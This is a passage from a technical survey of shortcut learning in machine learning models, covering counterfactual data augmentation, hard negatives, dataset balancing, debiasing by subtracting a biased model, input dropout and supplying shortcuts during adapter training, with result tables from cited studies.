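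Researchers call this *counterfactually augmented data*. Each original example now has five versions. Three of them share a hypothesis, but each has a different label, so within this group the hypothesis alone leaves log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of uncertainty about the label.

| Training examples | Hypothesis-only model, ordinary test | BERT, ordinary test | BERT, rewritten premises |
|---|---|---|---|
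| 8,300 ordinary | 60.2% | 77.8% | 44.6% |
| 8,300 ordinary and rewritten | 44.0% | 73.5% | 64.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary | 69.0% | 90.4% | 54.3% |

Increasing BERT's training set from 8,300 ordinary examples to sixty times as many raised its accuracy on rewritten premises by about 10 points. Replacing most of the 8,300 with rewritten examples instead raised it by 20 points, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about 4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the rewritten examples, because the same procedure produced the rewritten examples used for training and testing.

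Kaushik and colleagues also had workers rewrite film reviews to reverse their verdicts. Simple models had used words such as "horror" and "romantic" to guess the verdict. The workers left these words in place, so each now appeared with both verdicts and no longer helped predict either. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews when trained on the original and rewritten reviews together, and 80.0% when trained on the same number of original reviews alone. Amazon reviews are a more independent test than rewritten film reviews.

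A program can sometimes produce such examples without writers. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) does this for models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. The method keeps the claim, deletes a necessary part of the evidence, and changes the label to "not enough information" or "not supporting". It also adds an irrelevant sentence to the original evidence and keeps the label, so the model can't learn to change its answer after every edit. The program needs a reliable way to tell which deletions matter, and this method uses agreement between several models.

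### Negatives that differ in the right way

The same rule applies when a model learns to tell correct matches from incorrect ones. If a photograph shows a dog on a beach and all the wrong captions describe kitchens and cars, the model can find the right caption from the word "beach" alone. If "a cat on a beach" is added as a wrong caption, the model must also use the animal. Researchers call wrong captions that closely resemble the right one *hard negatives* or *matched negatives*.

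*COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) adds matched image–caption pairs to the training data of a model that matches photographs with text. Adding 20,892 examples improved results even on the ordinary test set, where counterfactual examples had sometimes worsened results in earlier studies. Keeping only the examples that human annotators had labelled correctly made little difference.

*SALAD* (2025) prompts a language model to write negatives by changing only the kinds of words that affect the label. To find them, it tests which parts of speech reduce a classifier's accuracy when altered. This test may miss words that the classifier wrongly ignores. If the classifier ignores numbers, for example, altering them won't reduce its accuracy, so *SALAD* won't prompt for negatives that differ only in a number.

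In drug discovery, if a molecule binds one protein, a matched negative would pair the same molecule with a second protein that it failed to bind in the laboratory. Using untested pairs as negatives is cheaper but less reliable.

### When the edits are too narrow

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten examples helped models on other datasets, but no more than the same number of ordinary examples. The rewritten examples sometimes made models less robust on examples designed to be difficult.

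Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain this with a hypothesis about two children who are eating. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" would reverse the label. If writers change only verbs, the word "two" appears equally often with both labels, just like "horror" in the film reviews. The model then learns from the verbs and neglects the numbers, as it would any other relevant feature that the writers left unchanged.

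The proof is for a linear model whose reliable and misleading features have equal total strength (the sum of the features' squared averages). If the edits change reliable features that make up less than about 77% of the reliable strength, the model does worse than it would with no edits. The test is demanding because the misleading features become completely unrelated to the label.

One experiment with real sentences used models trained on 1,400 examples, half of them edited in a single way, such as inserting text. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the model trained on ordinary examples scored 69.3%.

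Edited data can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Writers often produced contradictions by adding "not", so negation predicted contradiction even better than in the original dataset. On sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

The objection is to narrow edits, not to the design rule itself. Joshi and He found that including more kinds of edit, with the number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on another dataset. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated rewrites of film reviews that changed more of the text than crowd workers' minimal edits did. Training on these rewrites gave better results on most tests with other kinds of review, although training on the workers' edits did better on tests that people had written in the same way. Language models have since made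 varied edits easier to produce, and *COFFEQA* (2026) describes a shift from human writers to specially trained generators and then to prompted language models. But generated edits can have their own patterns, so the builder still has to check what they change.

In recent robot experiments, Xing and colleagues filmed a third object from both viewpoints, which also helped their policy with combinations that the new demonstrations didn't include. The benefit of a modest amount of variation can therefore transfer. But Perturbot's decoys helped only outside the gripper's path, because edits have to stay valid.

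### Can balancing go too far?

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) raises a more general objection. It considers a dataset of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then probably misjudge "not very good". If word pairs were balanced as well, a model could still memorise combinations of three words, and so on. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing in the dataset that predicts the label.

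The design rule makes the label hard to predict from the remaining input alone but predictable from both inputs together. This avoids the second problem because it doesn't require removing every correlation. In the four texts, the first word adds a full bit of information about the label beyond what the second word provides, which is the intended result. The first problem remains, because a model may use both inputs and still combine them by memorisation.

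Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of the correlations that balancing removes are useful knowledge. For example, a model asked who the US president is should have a sensible default answer, even though the answer would be different for 2019 or for an episode of *The West Wing*. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm. They accept that balancing reduces some shortcuts, but they prefer training on texts with richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and building models that can decline to answer.

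The loss of defaults matters for any forecast in probabilities. After balancing, a model that receives a blurred photograph will give an open umbrella a probability of 50%, although 90% of such umbrellas are open. If balancing changed only how common each answer is, a programmer can correct this after training:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p_bal(y | x, c) × p(y | x) / p_bal(y | x)

where p_bal refers to the balanced dataset and p to the setting where people will use the model. For the blurred photograph, the two products are 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 and 0.5 × 0.1/0.5, which gives 90% again. A clear photograph of a closed umbrella still gets the answer "no". The correction fails if the added photographs differ from the originals in other ways, for example because people chose unusually clear ones.

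### Subtracting what a biased model predicts

Because researchers can't always find or write new partners for old examples, some methods instead change how strongly each existing example affects training. The simplest methods give less weight to examples that a weak model gets right. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) uses a small network to find these examples, on the assumption that a rule simple enough for this network to learn is probably a shortcut. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) warns that this may not work when a large share of the images contain the shortcut, because there are then few exceptions to learn from.

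Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, adjust the prediction instead of the weight. They first train a biased model b that receives only the misleading information. They then freeze it and train the main model q so that the two work well together:

p̂(y) ∝ q(y | x, c) × b(y | x)

Only q is used at test time. The biased model already accounts for the shortcut during training, so q can lower the training loss less by learning it.

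In the original umbrella dataset, the biased model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the main model starts at 50% for both answers, the combined probability of "yes" is also 0.9. Each open umbrella then pushes the main model towards "yes" with a strength of 0.1, the remaining error, and each closed umbrella pushes it towards "no" with a strength of 0.9. The totals are 90 × 0.1 = 9 towards "yes" and 10 × 0.9 = 9 towards "no", so a general preference for "yes" would not reduce the loss, and the main model has to respond to the photograph. In ordinary training, the totals would be 45 and 5, so the main model would begin by learning to answer "yes".

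Multiplying the predictions is correct if the misleading information and everything else are independent once the answer is known, and if all answers are equally common. Clark and colleagues broke the first condition by adding a hint to each example, along with a second mark that revealed when the hint was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the biased model's predictions in those cases. When tested alone, it gave the label in the hint an average probability of 22.5%, below the 33% expected if it had ignored the hint.

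One method lets the main model learn how much to trust a biased model for each example, and adds a penalty to keep this trust from falling to zero. It was tested on a version of VQA v2 in which the usual answers change between training and testing. For example, the most common answer about sports is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The biased model received only the type of question.

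| Training method | Accuracy when the usual answers change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% |
| Less weight on examples the biased model gets right | 40.1% |
| Multiplied predictions | 39.9% |
| Multiplied predictions with learned trust | 48.7% |
| The same, with the penalty | 52.1% |

The simple version barely helped. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, so the last figure is probably too optimistic. In a reading comprehension task, the full method raised the score from 42.5 to 51.8 on passages with a misleading extra sentence, but lowered it from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary passages.

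He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently developed the same idea and showed how much the results depend on the biased model. They subtracted three biased models while training three main models on SNLI. The table shows the results for two of the main models, BERT and a simpler model that compares the two sentences' words regardless of order.

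| Biased model | Its own accuracy | BERT's accuracy | Simpler model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| Reads only the hypothesis | 61.8% | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| Uses overlapping words, negation and length | 76.7% | 86.5% | 75.0% |
| Adds up the words of each sentence | 81.2% | 84.7% | 62.6% |

The more the biased model can do, the more accuracy the main model loses on ordinary examples. A biased model with 81% accuracy relies on more than shortcuts, because the words in two sentences are good evidence of how the sentences are related. Subtracting the biased model therefore also removes useful knowledge, and the simpler main model had little else to learn.

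Subtraction also can't help when the biased model predicts every training label perfectly, because, as He and colleagues show, such examples contribute no gradient. They added the correct label to the hypothesis in some training examples and a random label in the rest. When 90% had the correct label, accuracy on a test with random labels added to the hypotheses fell by about 20 points with ordinary training and by at most about 5 with subtraction. When all the training examples had the correct label, accuracy was at chance with both methods, and the researchers conclude that such a case needs new or augmented data.

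Other methods try to remove the shortcut from the model's internal features. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes adversarial training, in which the model learns features that help one classifier predict the correct answer but prevent a second from predicting the shortcut. In medicine, for example, the second classifier may predict which hospital an image came from. Adversarial training reduces accuracy when the removed information is also relevant to the answer, as it would be if one hospital treated sicker patients.

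The patient's history isn't misleading for the hospital forecaster, so it would be a mistake to discard the prediction based on it at test time. A programmer could train one model without the number of days, freeze it, train a second model that uses the number of days to improve on the first, and keep both at test time. BayesVLA combines its two parts for robots in a similar way. Training the forecaster in two stages would give the second model a clear task, but it wouldn't make a gain of 0.01 bits any larger.

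### Hiding the dominant input

A programmer can also hide the input that the model prefers in a random share of training examples. This is *input dropout*. If the model can tell when the input is missing, and the programmer hides it with probability d, the average benefit of the covariate becomes

(1 − d) × I(Y; C | X) + d × I(Y; C)

Suppose X and Y are both perfect copies of the covariate C, a fair bit. C adds no information about Y when X is present, but hiding X in 20% of examples raises C's average benefit to 0.2 bits. Hiding X can therefore help even when X duplicates C, but it doesn't help with crossing, where I(Y; C) is also zero.

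The method assumes that the covariate is useful without the hidden input. If a patient's history is missing, a model can infer little about the patient from the number of days until a visit, so hiding the whole history would mostly train the model to guess. Hiding only the last recorded state, or details that identify the patient, makes more sense. In the path-finding task described earlier, hiding some of the supplied answer tokens helped models learn to use the question, though only on small graphs.

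A model may also learn to use the covariate only when the other input is missing. When both copies are present, the training loss is the same whichever one the model uses, so dropout doesn't determine which it will use if they later disagree. Dropout can reduce ordinary accuracy because part of the training is on a harder task that may never arise in use. Accuracy will probably fall further if the blank value looks like a real measurement, such as a zero in a blood test.

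### Supplying the shortcut during training

Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead give the model the shortcut in a form that they can later remove (*Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*). They work with image generators that produce new pictures of a particular person. An *adapter*, a small network added to a frozen generator, receives a photograph of the person, and a written prompt describes the new picture, for example the same person snarling.

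In training, the adapter usually has to help the generator reproduce the same photograph that the adapter received. That photograph already shows the pose and expression, so the prompt adds no information about them. The trained adapter copies a smile from the photograph even when the prompt specifies a snarl.

The researchers extract the pose and expression from each training photograph and pass them to the generator through a separate, frozen module called a ControlNet. Encoding them in the adapter then does little to reduce the training loss, so the adapter can specialise in the person's identity. After training, the researchers remove the module, and the prompt controls the pose and expression again. A second version uses a LoRA, a small set of additional weights, to absorb the general style of the training photographs.

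| Training | Head angle error | Match to the expected expression | Match to the person's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 16.1° | 0.35 | 0.715 |
| Style supplied by a LoRA | 13.3° | 0.46 | 0.671 |
| Pose and expression supplied by a ControlNet | 12.7° | 0.58 | 0.712 |

The researchers measured errors in head angle and expression against the picture the generator produced for the same prompt without an adapter. The ControlNet version came closer to this picture with almost no loss of identity, while the LoRA version lost some likeness. All the results come from pictures of people made with one generator and one type of adapter.

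This method requires the builder to know the shortcut and have a module that can supply it. It also depends on pretraining, because the generator could already follow a prompt about expressions. Otherwise, removing the module would have left nothing to determine the expression. A hospital couldn't use the method to hide a patient's last recorded state, because the forecast still needs that state after training.

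### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends first on whether the pairs contain the missing information, and then on whether the existing records could provide it.

1. **Measure the missing information.** Train the same design with and without the covariate, and compare the losses on new patients, scenes or questions. A difference near zero can mean that the covariate adds nothing or that training has stalled, so check the pairing rule as well. Look for cases in which the remaining input is the same or very similar, the covariate differs, and the target differs too. If a shortcut could identify the training record, count that as part of the remaining input.

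2. **Re-pair or re-slice the records if they contain valid new targets.** A hospital that always used a patient's last visit as the target can use the earlier visits too. In few-shot learning, where class numbers are arbitrary, the programmer can reassign them for each task. Each new target has to be what would really follow from the changed covariate. Copying the old target is valid only if the covariate shouldn't affect it.

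3. **Collect new combinations if the records don't contain them.** If every patient returns after 180 days, no slicing rule can produce a 90-day outcome. The hospital could, where it is safe, randomly assign some patients to return after 90 or 270 days. Random assignment would also stop an early appointment from being a sign of illness. For robots, the equivalent is to record several tasks in the same scene. New data should vary in more than one way, so that the model doesn't learn to respond only to the kind of change that was easiest to collect.

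4. **Change the objective only if some information remains.** Subtraction suits a shortcut that a weak model can capture without learning much of the real task. Input dropout suits a covariate that is informative by itself. Supplying the shortcut suits a pretrained model that already responds correctly to the covariate. If the trained model has good access to the information but learns slowly, longer training may be enough. An objective that rewards a link between instruction and action, like the one in LangForce, belongs here too, since it can only strengthen links that the data or pretraining provide.

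Whatever the remedy, the builder should keep some controlled swaps out of both training and the choice of settings. For the hospital, these would be patients with two later visits at different intervals, including some who improved and some who got worse. The builder should also report accuracy on ordinary patients, because accuracy can rise on the swaps while falling on the cases doctors see most often.
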